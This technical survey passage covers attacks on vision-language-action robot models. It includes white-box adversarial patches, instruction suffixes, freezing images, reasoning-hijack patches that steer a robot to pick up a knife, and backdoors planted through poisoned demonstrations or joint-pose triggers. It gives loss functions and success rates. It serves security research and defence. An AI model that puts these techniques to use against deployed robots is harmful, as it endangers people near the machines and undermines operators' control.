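# Attacks on vision-language-action models by level of access: weights, queries and training data

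## How vision-language-action models work and how attackers are described

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a language instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", to robot actions. Conventional robots use separate programs for perception, planning and control, whereas a VLA does all three in one network. Engineers usually make a VLA by taking a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) and training it further on recordings of robots at work. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats RT-2 as the turning point. RT-2 represented robot actions as tokens, the word-like units that a language model reads and writes.

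In this design, the camera image, the instruction, the robot's joint readings and the training recordings all affect the model's output, so an attacker can target any of them. Because the output controls a physical arm, a wrong output makes the arm move incorrectly.

### From camera image to movement

OpenVLA, a model with about 7 billion parameters, is a convenient example because its weights, code and training data are public and attack papers often target it. According to *OpenVLA* (2024), the paper that introduced it, each control step begins with one camera image of 224 by 224 pixels and the text of the instruction. Two encoders process the image separately. SigLIP captures what things are, and DINOv2 adds finer spatial information. Each encoder cuts the image into 256 patches and turns every patch into a vector of numbers. The model joins the two vectors for each patch, and a small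 network called the projector converts the result into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then receives the image patches and the instruction as one sequence and produces seven tokens. Three tokens encode a change in the gripper's position, three encode a change in its orientation, and the last opens or closes it. The robot carries out the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

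After the projector, the backbone receives image patches and words in one sequence and can use any of them to compute any part of the action. A few altered patches in a corner of the image can therefore affect the whole movement. Attackers exploit this with adversarial patches, which are small optimised images placed in the camera's view to change the model's output.

Each of the seven tokens stands for a small range of values, because a language model has no native way to output "1.3 centimetres to the left". OpenVLA takes the range of each action dimension, from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the actions in the training data, and divides it into 256 equal bins. It then overwrites the 256 least-used entries in Llama's vocabulary with one token per bin. On a scale normalised to run from −1 to 1, each bin is $2/256 \approx 0.008$ wide. If the range for sideways movement were −2 to +2 centimetres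 per step, a bin would cover about 0.16 millimetres.

Making the model output a wrong token is not enough by itself, because neighbouring tokens produce almost the same arm movement. A useful attack has to shift the output by many bins, or shift it in the same direction over successive steps. The training data also limits the range of each OpenVLA action, so large errors have to build up over time.

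π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, has a different kind of output. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, start from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model called PaliGemma and add an "action expert", a separate set of about 300 million weights that handles the robot's state and actions. The model takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, and it outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions as continuous numbers. It computes them by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion method behind image generators. Training works as follows. Take a recorded chunk of actions $A$, draw random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mix them in proportion $\tau$, a number between 0 and 1:

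$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture together with the observation $o$ and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the recorded actions. Its loss is the squared error

$$\left\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \epsilon) \right\|^2$$

(Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, which does not fit their own rule for generating actions.) To act, the model starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the predicted direction:

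$$A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\, v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$$

After the tenth step, $\tau$ reaches 1 and the noise has become a movement. The computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card: 14 for the image encoders, 32 for the pass over images and text, and 27 for all ten refinement steps.

The model processes the images and text once per chunk, and all ten steps reuse the result, so a corrupted image affects every step. Its effect also lasts longer than in OpenVLA. On robots that run at 50 actions a second, Black and colleagues execute 25 actions before the model computes again, so one corrupted image can control half a second of motion. A disturbance that appears and disappears between two image readings has no effect. The random starting noise also makes attacks harder for someone who can only watch, since the same scene can produce somewhat different movements on different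 runs.

Many newer systems mix the two approaches. *π0.5* (2025) describes a successor that first learns from action tokens, which make training faster, and then adds flow matching for quick and fine-grained control. The tokens come from a scheme called FAST, which rewrites a sequence of actions as frequencies and then compresses them, as *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) explains. Before it moves, the π0.5 model also generates a short subtask, such as "pick up the plate". In the model's mathematical formulation, the movement depends on that subtask and not on the user's original words, so if an attacker can corrupt the subtask, the action expert will competently carry out the wrong one. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaces OpenVLA's token output with a small network that emits continuous values, and lets the model take several camera images. Two models called OpenVLA can therefore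 differ in the output layer that an attacker wants to influence.

Whatever the output type, the robot may act on it with little further processing or checking. In the π0.5 robots, simple controllers drive the joints towards the model's target positions, with no further trajectory planning and no collision detection.

### Training, and the operator's private copy

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning, which means imitating demonstrations. A demonstration is a recorded robot episode with its images, instruction, joint states and actions, typically made by a person steering the robot by remote control. Li and colleagues define the loss as an average over the dataset. For $N$ demonstrations it comes to

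$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,\le t},\, l_i\big)$$

Here $l_i$ is the instruction of demonstration $i$, $o_{i,\le t}$ is everything observed in that demonstration up to time $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is the action recorded at time $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the recorded action. OpenVLA uses ordinary next-token prediction, with the loss computed only on the action tokens, while π0 replaces the logarithm with the squared error above.

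This loss does not measure whether the recorded action was a good one, so a false demonstration affects the weights in the same way as a true one. Data poisoning relies on this. The *OpenVLA* paper reports an accidental case. In the original version of BridgeData V2, a widely used robot dataset, every demonstration began with an action of all zeros. A model trained on the raw recordings frequently predicted zeros and froze in the middle of a task, and deleting the first step of each demonstration mostly fixed the problem. The case shows that a systematic error in the data can carry over into a robot's behaviour, and that researchers may not find the cause until the robot misbehaves. Because the error was in every demonstration, the case cannot be used to estimate how few bad demonstrations would do harm.

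A robot's vision-language-action model is usually built in three stages. It starts as a public vision-language model. *VLM4VLA* (2026) lists the QwenVL, PaliGemma and Kosmos families among the common choices, along with the Llama-based backbone of OpenVLA. A laboratory then trains that model on a large pool of robot data. OpenVLA was trained on 970,000 episodes from the Open X-Embodiment collection, using 64 data-centre graphics processors for two weeks, while π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of its makers' own recordings plus open datasets. Finally, the operator fine-tunes the result on the robot and tasks at hand, which takes far less data and computing. The *OpenVLA* experiments needed only 10 to 150 demonstrations of a task. With LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights (here 1.4% of the total), fine-tuning took 10 to 15 hours on one graphics processor and reached a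 success rate of 68.2%, against 69.7% for full fine-tuning.

Attackers can exploit different things at each stage. Anyone can download and study the public models. The private copy is not available this way, but it descends from them, so an attacker can use the public ancestor as a surrogate model (a model the attacker holds and uses to prepare an attack on one they do not). It is unclear how closely the two still resemble each other. Li and colleagues say that developers typically freeze the image encoder or tune it only lightly, which would leave the private model's encoder nearly identical to the public one. In the OpenVLA experiments, however, freezing the encoder during fine-tuning cut success from 69.7% to 47.0%, so an operator who wants a good robot has reason to let it change. The last dataset is small, which helps an attacker who can tamper with it. One bad demonstration among 50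 gives a poisoning rate (the share of training demonstrations that the attacker made or altered) of 2%.

### LIBERO and the measures of success

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, and attack researchers have adopted it as a common test. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded by remote control. Attack papers mostly use four groups of ten:

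- LIBERO-Spatial, where the robot must put a bowl on a plate and tell the right bowl from an identical one by its location
- LIBERO-Object, where the task stays the same and the object changes ("pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket")
- LIBERO-Goal, where the objects and their arrangement stay fixed and the goal changes
- LIBERO-Long, also written LIBERO-10, where the robot must complete several actions in sequence

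One such suite has 500 demonstrations, so a poisoning rate of 1% means five of them.

The simulator checks logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, and ends the episode as a success when all of them hold. Each trial counts as either a success or a failure, which makes results easy to compare but is a crude measure of safety. An arm that swings through the space where a person would stand still succeeds if it then sets the bowl down correctly, whereas stopping harmlessly counts as a failure. Simulation also lets an experimenter paste a patch or trigger straight into the image, without glare, shadows or printing errors.

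Two measures recur. The clean success rate is the share of tasks the robot completes when no attack or trigger is present. The attack success rate has no agreed definition. For an untargeted attack, one that merely makes the robot fail, some papers count failed trials. That figure includes failures that would have happened anyway, so a robot that completes 60% of its tasks undisturbed already shows a 40% "attack success" before anyone attacks it. *BadVLA* (2025), a paper on backdoors, uses a formula that corrects for this:

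$$\mathrm{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1-\frac{SR_{w}}{\widehat{SR}_{w}}\right)\cdot\frac{SR_{w/o}}{\widehat{SR}_{w/o}}\right)$$

$SR_w$ and $SR_{w/o}$ are the attacked model's success rates with and without the trigger, and the hats mark the same rates for an untouched model. Suppose the untouched model always succeeds, and the attacked one completes 80% of its tasks without the trigger and none with it. The formula gives 80%, while counting the failed trials with the trigger gives 100%. Readers need to check which measure each paper reports before comparing percentages.

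In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses what the robot should do, and only trials in which the robot does exactly that should count as successes. This count is harder to inflate because a robot seldom performs the chosen movement by chance.

### What an attacker can read, change and reach

Attackers differ in whether they want the model to fail or to take a chosen action, and in how much of the model they can read. A white-box attacker can read the victim model's architecture and weights, and so can compute its gradients to work out how to change each pixel or word to push the output in a given direction. A grey-box attacker can read part of the model, such as its vision encoder. A black-box attacker cannot read any of the model but may be able to watch what it does.

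Attackers also differ in what they can change. During operation, they may alter the instruction, the camera feed or the objects on the table. Before deployment, they may alter the demonstrations, the loss function or the weights. Attacks before deployment often plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that is learned in training or written into the weights and stays inactive until a trigger appears. The trigger can be a word, an object, an image pattern or a posture of the robot.

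A backdoor must first be planted and later triggered, and the second step can require physical presence even when the first does not. A contributor can upload a poisoned dataset remotely, but somebody must still put the trigger object in front of the camera, unless the object is common enough to appear there by chance. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the starting position of the robot's joints as the trigger, and its imagined attacker is a maintenance technician who sets the arm's pose during routine calibration. How such a trigger reaches the model depends on the model's inputs. π0 receives joint angles directly as numbers, whereas the original OpenVLA could detect a posture only through the camera image.

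The table sets out the main combinations.

| Attacker | Can read | Can change | Who could be in this position | Must be near the robot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victim's architecture, weights and gradients | Images, scene or instruction during operation | Anyone, if the operator runs a public model unchanged; otherwise an insider or a thief | For a printed patch or an object, yes; for an instruction or camera feed reachable by network, no |
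| Grey-box | Part of the victim, such as its vision encoder | Images, scene or instruction during operation | Anyone, if the operator kept a public component unchanged | As for white-box |
| Black-box with a surrogate | A related model, and nothing of the victim | Images, scene or instruction during operation | Anyone who can download a related public model | As for white-box |
| Black-box with queries | The victim's outputs or visible movements | Inputs, over many attempts | A user of the robot or of its software interface | Usually, unless the robot accepts remote commands |
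| In control of training | Everything | Data, loss function and weights before delivery | A training contractor or the publisher of a model | Only to present the trigger |
| Data-only | Demonstrations, and possibly a surrogate; neither the training nor the resulting model | Demonstrations before training | A contributor to a shared dataset, or someone who records for the operator | Possibly to record, and usually to present the trigger |

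An attacker's place in the table can change when an operator modifies the model. Someone who downloads OpenVLA has white-box access to every robot that runs the public weights unmodified. If an operator fine-tunes those weights privately, the download is only a surrogate for the operator's version. Papers sometimes defend a white-box assumption on the grounds that VLA weights are public. That justifies the assumption for the public model and for an attacker who tampers with the model and redistributes it, but not for a run-time attack on a privately fine-tuned copy. An attack developed on the public version and used unchanged on the private one is a transfer attack, and only tests on the private version can establish that it works.

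### The same label for different kinds of access

Papers tend to describe attackers as "white-box" or "black-box" rather than by their access to weights, queries and training data, and leave other details to the threat-model section. The meanings of the two terms also vary between papers.

*BadVLA* calls its attacker white-box because they have the model's architecture and pre-trained weights. But that term omits the attacker's most important ability, which is control over training. They can add training samples, rewrite the loss function and steer the optimisation, as a firm that trains models for customers could. A white-box attacker in the usual sense uses the model to compute gradients for designing a patch, but cannot change the model itself.

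Guo and colleagues call their setting black-box. Their attacker knows nothing of the victim's architecture, weights or training process, and may use a surrogate model to choose the trigger. The attacker can also write to the victim's training data, which is a considerable power. The paper compares its attack with earlier backdoors and marks *BadVLA* as lacking black-box capability, which is fair if only the attacker's read access is considered. The comparison doesn't cover whether the attacker must touch the robot's arm before each attack.

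*When Alignment Fails* (Yan, Xie and colleagues, 2025) defines a black-box attacker as one who observes the model's actions, trajectories or scores but has no access to its internals. Yet the black-box attacks in its test suite, VLA-Fool, include fixed phrases attached to the instruction and ordinary image noise, neither of which requires the attacker to observe anything. The paper's review of earlier work applies the term more broadly still, to prompts optimised on one model and transferred to another, and to changes in lighting and object position.

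Surveys classify attacks in different ways, so they offer no single standard. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on robot vision into white-box and black-box, and each of those into digital and physical. The survey of VLA safety by Li, Yin and colleagues divides attacks into those during training and those during operation. An attacker with access only to training data and one who adds noise to an image during operation could both count as black-box under the first scheme, but they belong to different categories under the second.

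"Black-box" therefore covers attackers with very different access. It can mean an attacker who sends thousands of queries and learns from every answer, one who prepares everything on a surrogate model and gets a single try, one who never looks at the victim model, or one who influenced the victim's training. These attackers can't be ranked on a single scale, because one limited to queries sees outputs but can't alter the model, while one limited to training data can alter the model but never sees its outputs. A high success rate with one kind of access is no evidence of success with another, and anyone who calls an attack "more realistic because it is black-box" has to specify the access it requires.

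## Attacks that use the victim model's own weights and gradients

Whether an outsider can get white-box access to a robot's model depends on which model the robot runs and how much the operator has changed it.

### Public weights, closed weights and private copies

OpenVLA is fully public, and so are several models from Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence (2025) released the code and weights of π0 in February 2025, and its *openpi* repository now also holds π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs action tokens. The π0 release included checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that the company had already fine-tuned for the LIBERO benchmark and for two common robot platforms, ALOHA and DROID. Researchers can use these checkpoints as white-box victims without training a model themselves.

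Physical Intelligence offers its newest models through the Pi API, which has been in beta since 13 October 2026. Customers upload data, fine-tune a model and receive actions from the company's servers. According to Understanding Robots' *Why the emergence of robotics APIs is a big deal for the industry*, customers of this kind of service do not see the weights, so they lack white-box access even to a model trained on their own demonstrations. A competitor, Generalist, opened a waitlist for a similar service on the same day. Figure, which makes the VLA Helix, has so far talked only about selling its software together with its robots. Google DeepMind kept Gemini Robotics 2 in private preview, according to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, and announced a successor in November 2026 (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*).

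Closed weights can still leak. Some customers need the model to run on the robot itself because a distant server would respond too slowly, and Google DeepMind makes a light version of Gemini Robotics 2 that runs without a network connection. Understanding Robots warns that weights stored on a robot are hard to secure, particularly when another company builds the hardware. A closed model may also be built on a public one. Physical Intelligence built its April 2026 model, π0.7, on Google's open Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and added an action expert with 860 million, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. An attacker who downloads Gemma 3 can learn much of π0.7's architecture, but not the action expert or any changes that robot training made to Gemma's weights.

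Private fine-tuning similarly hides a model's weights. Physical Intelligence found that 1 to 20 hours of robot data was enough to fine-tune π0 for a variety of tasks. If the public weights are $\theta_0$ and the operator's version is $\theta_0 + d$, the attacker can compute gradients only at $\theta_0$. Using them against the operator's model is a transfer attack, though they may still point in a useful direction when $d$ is small.

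### What the attacker computes

White-box attacks on a running robot nearly all solve some version of one problem:

$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbb{E}_{(o,l)\sim\mathcal D}\left[\mathcal L\big(f_\theta(o\oplus\delta,\ l)\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the victim model, $o$ a camera image, $l$ an instruction, and $\delta$ the attacker's change to the image. The loss $\mathcal L$ measures how far the model's output is from what the attacker wants. $\mathcal D$ is a collection of scenes and instructions, and averaging over it produces a change that works in more than one situation. $\mathcal S$ is the set of changes the attacker can make.

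The attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input to lower a loss, whereas training adjusts the weights. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of $\mathcal L$ with respect to $\delta$, moves $\delta$ slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clips the result to keep it inside $\mathcal S$. Researchers call this projected gradient descent.

An attacker who has the weights can use one backward pass through the network to compute how a small change in each pixel value of an image would affect the loss. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 of these values. An attacker who could see only the outputs, and who changed one value at a time, would need about 150,000 trials to learn the same thing about a single image.

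The attacks differ in their choice of $\mathcal S$. A patch attack allows any colours inside a small region, so the attacker can print the patch and lay it on a table. Other attacks change the whole image but limit how much each pixel may change. A limit of 4/255 allows a change of at most about 1.6% of the brightness range, which people hardly notice. An attacker can't print such faint noise over an entire room, so these attacks also require breaking into the camera feed. A small pixel limit therefore makes the attack harder to notice but requires more access, so the papers that treat it as the stricter condition are right only about visibility.

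### Three ways to push an arm off course

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) were among the first to design losses specifically for VLAs, in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They attack OpenVLA with a patch that covers 5% of the image, roughly 50 by 50 pixels. Their losses take the physical size or direction of the movement into account, because an ordinary attack on a classifier only lowers the probability of the correct answer, which in OpenVLA may just select a neighbouring bin and barely change the movement.

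The action-discrepancy objective pushes the robot towards the largest possible error. For each dimension $i$ of the movement, the attacker finds the end of the permitted range that lies farthest from the correct action $y_i$. If the correct action is 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, that end is −1. Choosing the most probable of the 256 bins is a hard jump that has no useful gradient, so the attacker works with a weighted average of all the bins:

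$$\tilde y_i=\sum_{b=1}^{256}p_{i,b}\,v_b \qquad\qquad \mathcal L=\mathbb E\sum_i\left(\tilde y_i-y_i^{\text{far}}\right)^2$$

$p_{i,b}$ is the probability that the model gives to bin $b$, and $v_b$ is the bin's value. Minimising the loss shifts probability across many bins towards the far end.

The objective for movement direction concerns only the gripper's displacement in space. With $y$ as the correct displacement and $\hat y$ as the one the model predicts when the patch is in view, the attacker minimises

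$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\left[\alpha\,\frac{\hat y\cdot y}{\|\hat y\|\,\|y\|}+\frac{\beta}{\|\hat y-y\|}\right]$$

The first term is smallest when the arm moves in exactly the opposite direction, and the second shrinks as the error grows.

To make the model output a chosen action, the attacker picks the bin for that action and raises its probability, using the same cross-entropy loss that developers use for training. In the main experiments the chosen value is zero, so the arm should stop moving along one axis or turning about it.

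In simulation, the four LIBERO versions of OpenVLA failed 23.5% of their tasks without a patch and 28.3% with a patch of random noise. The action-discrepancy patch raised the failure rate to 100% when it targeted all three position axes, and the direction patch raised it to 89.7%. The chosen-action patch also reached 100% on the three position axes, but only 67.6% when it suppressed one of the rotations, because a robot can pick up a bowl without that rotation.

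The plain classifier attack, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, already caused 99.8% failures, so the new losses were not needed to make the robot fail. The action-discrepancy loss did cause larger errors, with actions deviating by 21.0% of the largest possible deviation, against 14.1% for the baseline. It also transferred better to models with different weights. Wang and colleagues made a second set of patches on the general OpenVLA model with real-world recordings, then tested them on the LIBERO versions. The action-discrepancy patch still caused 100% failures, the plain one 78.8% and the direction patch 70.7%. The paper labels these results "Physical", after the recordings, but the tests took place in the simulator. Even the first set is strictly white-box only for the LIBERO-Long model on which it was made, since the other three models have their own fine-tuned weights.

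The physical test used a UR10e industrial arm with a fixed webcam. The main text describes 100 trials on three kinds of task, while the supplement lists four tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate and turning a pot upright. Counting only tasks that the robot completed without the patch, Wang and colleagues report an average failure rate of 43%. That is less than half of the simulated figure, though it measures the patch's effect more directly because it excludes ordinary failures. In LIBERO, they pasted the patch into the image at a fixed place where it covered no relevant object, and did not rotate or distort it. A printed patch has to work despite changes in angle and light, though they had applied random distortions while optimising it.

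The chosen-action results again report the share of failed tasks, which is not evidence of control over the robot, because an arm that cannot move sideways will fail most tasks whatever else it does. The supplement has better evidence for individual steps. When the attackers targeted values such as 0.5 or −1.0 on one axis, the model's outputs came within about 0.05 to 0.13 of them on average. But repeating one value on one axis does not show that an attacker could make the robot pick up an object of their choice.

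### Text that carries the attack, and images that stop the robot

Attackers can also use gradients to choose words. Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, optimise text added to the instruction so that the model outputs harmful movements. The technique comes from jailbreaks of language models, where an optimised string at the end of a request makes a model give answers it would normally refuse. Because words can't be changed gradually as pixels can, these methods use the gradient to shortlist replacements, then run the model on them to see which works best. The attacker doesn't have to limit pixel changes or print anything, but must be able to write into the instruction that the robot receives.

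An attacker who controls only the image faces the opposite difficulty, because they do not know what the user will ask for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, look for an image that makes the robot stop whatever the instruction says. They select an output that produces no movement, either a "do nothing" token or the token that ends a sequence of actions, and solve

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \max_{p^*\in\text{Syn}(p)}\ \sum_{p^*\in\mathcal P^*}-\log \Pr(\text{freeze}\mid x',p^*)$$

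$x$ is the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $\mathcal P^*$ a set of 20 instructions. The inner part makes the attack harder by using gradients to find the most influential word in each instruction and swapping it for a synonym if that makes freezing less likely. "Put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and later "put the bowl on the see cable car". The outer part then changes the image until it works with all the resulting instructions.

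With a limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded on 73.3% of images for SpatialVLA (another open model), 95.4% for OpenVLA and 59.8% for π0. The test instructions always differed from those used in the optimisation. Optimising images for a single instruction gave success rates of only 20.1%, 17.0% and 2.5%. Most of the improvement comes from using many instructions, since 20 varied ones written by OpenAI's o3 model gave 70.1%, 93.4% and 49.1% without any synonym search. The min-max procedure adds two or three percentage points on SpatialVLA and OpenVLA, and about eleven on π0.

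Wang, Li and colleagues describe π0 as ending its action sequences with a special token, but the flow-matching π0 outputs a fixed number of continuous actions and has no such token. Their π0 result is probably for the token-based variant, π0-FAST, in which case it shows little about the flow-matching model.

Stopping a robot is easier than steering it because the attacker needs the same output at every moment. A motionless arm also keeps its camera's view fixed, so the altered pixels still fit, whereas an arm that moves wrongly carries the camera to a new viewpoint where they don't. An operator may also mistake the standstill for standby or a finished task. All the tests used simulated data and digitally altered images, with no physical robot. The attack on SpatialVLA almost never worked at a limit of 1/255 but worked more than 95% of the time at 8/255, so the reported success rates depend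 heavily on the limit chosen.

### Redirecting the robot's reasoning

Some VLAs produce an intermediate plan before they act. Developers add this step to improve performance and to let people see what the model is about to do. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested three such models. InstructVLA writes a subtask in words, MolmoAct draws the path the gripper should follow, and GraspVLA outputs a box around the target object and a grasp pose.

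Huang and colleagues tested how much the plan matters by giving each model the instruction from one task and the plan from another. GraspVLA completed the task in the plan 94.2% of the time and never completed the task in the instruction. In the other two models, the instruction and the plan had roughly equal influence.

Their patch exploits this dependence. If $r^*$ is the plan that the attacker wants and $\tilde o$ is the image with the patch in it, the core of the loss is

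$$\mathcal L=-\sum_t \log P_\theta\left(r^*_t \mid r^*_{<t},\,\tilde o,\,l\right)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{action}}$$

The first term raises the probability of the false plan token by token, and the second pulls the actions towards the movement the attacker wants, while the user's instruction stays the same. For physical use, additional terms make the patch look like an ordinary picture.

Huang and colleagues count a trial as a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task. The patch succeeded in 48.1% of trials on MolmoAct, 33.7% on InstructVLA and 75.8% on GraspVLA, an average of 52.5%. A patch optimised for actions alone, as in the chosen-action objective of Wang, Han and colleagues, averaged 5.5%. This is probably because a fixed patch that targets actions has to produce a different correct movement in every frame, while one that targets the plan only has to make it name the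 wrong object, and the model then generates the movements itself.

On InstructVLA, a patch optimised only for the false plan made the model write the attacker's subtask, but the arm then fell into repetitive movements, and the attacker's task succeeded in only 4.0% of trials. Adding the action term raised this to 33.7%. InstructVLA was also more sensitive to wording than MolmoAct. On one task, rephrasing the user's instruction cut success from 67.4% to 25.1% on InstructVLA, but only from 72.0% to 70.6% on MolmoAct.

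The area of the patch limits how well this attack works. When the patch covered about 1.9% of MolmoAct's input image, the robot mostly followed the user. At 2.6% the robot stood nearly still, and with larger patches it increasingly did what the attacker wanted. A small patch may therefore disrupt the robot without giving the attacker control of it.

GraspVLA also ran on a physical arm. The user asked for a carrot, and the attacker tried to make the robot pick up a knife instead. When the patch lay uncovered on the table, it corrupted at least one reasoning step in 13 of 15 trials, and the robot picked up the knife in 5 of the 15. Because there were so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the knife rate runs from about 12% to 62%. When the patch served as a tablecloth with objects on top, the robot carried out the attacker's task in 19 of 50 trials, and in 17 of 50 with a version that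 looked more like a normal picture. These are the strongest physical results among the attacks described so far, because the robot performed a specific action the attacker chose. The attack also required measurements of how the camera views the table and how the printer and camera distort colours, so the attacker needed information about the site as well as the model's weights.

The same experiments give some idea of how well the attack transfers to a model with different weights. Huang and colleagues optimised patches on a MolmoAct checkpoint fine-tuned on one robot dataset, then used them on the pretrained checkpoint. The attack's success rate fell from 48.1% to 18.4%. Between two versions of InstructVLA, one of which also receives the robot's joint state, it fell from 33.1% to 9.2%. The MolmoAct test reverses the realistic case, in which an attacker optimises patches on a public model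 and uses them against a private fine-tuned one. It still suggests that attacks meant to control a robot precisely transfer much less well than attacks meant to disrupt it, since the patches of Wang, Han and colleagues kept causing failures across fine-tuned versions.

### With only the vision encoder

*ADVLA* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies a grey-box attacker who has OpenVLA's image encoders and projector but cannot read the language model or compute gradients through it, and so cannot calculate what the robot will do.

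What they can do is make the image look different to the language model. Let $F_{\text{clean}}$ be the projector's output for the real image and $F$ its output for the altered one. The attacker maximises

$$1-\frac{F\cdot F_{\text{clean}}}{\|F\|\,\|F_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

which is zero when the two point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. With a limit of 4/255, four optimisation steps per camera frame raised the failure rate on LIBERO to about 90%, and six steps raised it to 100%. Restricting the changes to the 10% of image patches that receive most attention, often those that show the robot's arm, still produced 100%.

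An attacker therefore needs access to very little of the model to disrupt it. But because the loss contains no action, the attacker cannot choose which error the model makes, so this form of grey-box access is not enough for the knife attack. Zhang and colleagues also gave the attacker the victim model's own encoder and projector, which the attacker would not have had if the operator had fine-tuned those parts privately.

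The test ran in a simulator, which pauses while the attack computes a new disturbance for each frame. A physical robot would not pause, so the attack would be harder to carry out there than in the test. Each step takes about 0.06 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor, so six steps take 0.36 seconds, but OpenVLA takes a new image roughly every 0.17 seconds. Faster hardware would narrow that gap. Two steps would fit into 0.17 seconds, and in the experiment that used two steps, with a tighter limit of 2/255, failures reached 39%, against 24% for random noise.

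The four sets of results use such different definitions of success that their percentages cannot be ranked.

| Attack | Victims | Limit on the change | What counts as success | Simulated result | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | OpenVLA | Patch, 5% of the image | The user's task fails | Up to 100% | 43% |
| Wang, Li and colleagues | SpatialVLA, OpenVLA, π0 | 4/255 for every pixel | The image stops the model | 73.3%, 95.4%, 59.8% | Not tested |
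| Huang and colleagues | MolmoAct, InstructVLA, GraspVLA | Patch area | The robot completes the attacker's task | 48.1%, 33.7%, 75.8% | 5 of 15, 19 of 50 and 17 of 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | OpenVLA, encoder and projector only | 4/255 for every pixel | The user's task fails | About 90% to 100% | Not tested |

### Is white-box testing realistic?

A white-box attacker can put anything in front of the camera that a less informed attacker can. If a robot withstood every possible patch of a given size, it would also withstand those made by people who have never seen its weights. White-box testing therefore covers the worst case for that kind of change. It also avoids relying on secrecy, in line with the long-standing principle in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works.

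The worst case covers only attackers who can make the same changes, so a robot that resists every patch may still carry a backdoor from poisoned demonstrations. Experiments also try only a few optimisation methods, not every possible patch. A successful attack proves that the worst case is at least that bad, but an attack may fail only because the attacker chose a poor loss. The action-only patch never got GraspVLA to complete the attacker's task, but the TRAP patch did so in 75.8% of trials on the same model. GraspVLA would have seemed robust if testing had stopped after the first patch, which is why serious tests of a defence use an adaptive attacker. The analogy with cryptography is also imperfect, because a bank can replace a leaked key, while an operator whose weights leak has to retrain the model, and the new weights may have much the same weaknesses.

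Critics reply that real attackers seldom compute gradients, since a saboteur can make a robot fail by covering the lens or pulling a plug. Zhang and colleagues, who call their own grey-box setting more realistic, estimate that preparing one patch of the kind that Wang, Han and colleagues used takes about 15 hours on a data-centre processor. Wang, Li and colleagues concede that a black-box version of their attack would better reflect real threats. Some newer work covers both settings. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, optimises patches in two ways, one using the victim's gradients and the other using only the actions that the victim returns.

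The critics' argument is strongest against attacks that only make a robot fail, because crude sabotage does the same. It is weaker when the attacker wants the robot to hand over a knife, or to stop in a way that looks like ordinary standby, because covering the lens achieves neither.

Public weights further weaken the critics' argument, at least for robots that run a public model unchanged, because an attacker can simply download the weights. The person who places a patch also need not have computed it. A finished patch is an image file that anyone can print, and both Wang, Han and colleagues and Wang, Li and colleagues have published their code. Past attackers may have seldom computed gradients, but that may be a poor guide to what happens once somebody shares a patch. The worst case, an attacker with full access to the weights, is therefore an ordinary one for these robots, although attacks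 succeed less often in physical tests than in simulation.

For a privately fine-tuned robot, the critics have the stronger argument, because a white-box success rate doesn't estimate the risk, particularly for targeted attacks. The operator still has a good reason to run white-box tests on the private copy, because an employee or a thief could obtain the weights. With a closed model such as Gemini Robotics, only the developer and those it gives access to can run these tests, so the lack of published white-box attacks on closed models is not evidence that they are harder to fool than OpenVLA.

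## Attacks prepared on a different model

In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares a patch on a surrogate model without feedback from the victim model, and does not learn whether the patch works until the robot moves. The patch can work only if the two models process images in similar ways. Researchers have proposed three reasons why they might: the models may use the same public image encoder, descend from the same vision-language model, or have to solve the same problem, such as locating the robot's own arm in the picture.

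Any patch also hides part of the scene, and an unfamiliar square can disturb a robot whatever is printed on it. A transfer result therefore needs a control, usually a patch of random noise with the same size and position. Making the noise patch requires no surrogate model or gradients, so if it lowers the robot's success rate, only the additional drop caused by the adversarial patch is evidence of transfer. Several papers report this control for only some of the models they attack.

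### Knowing the model and knowing the data

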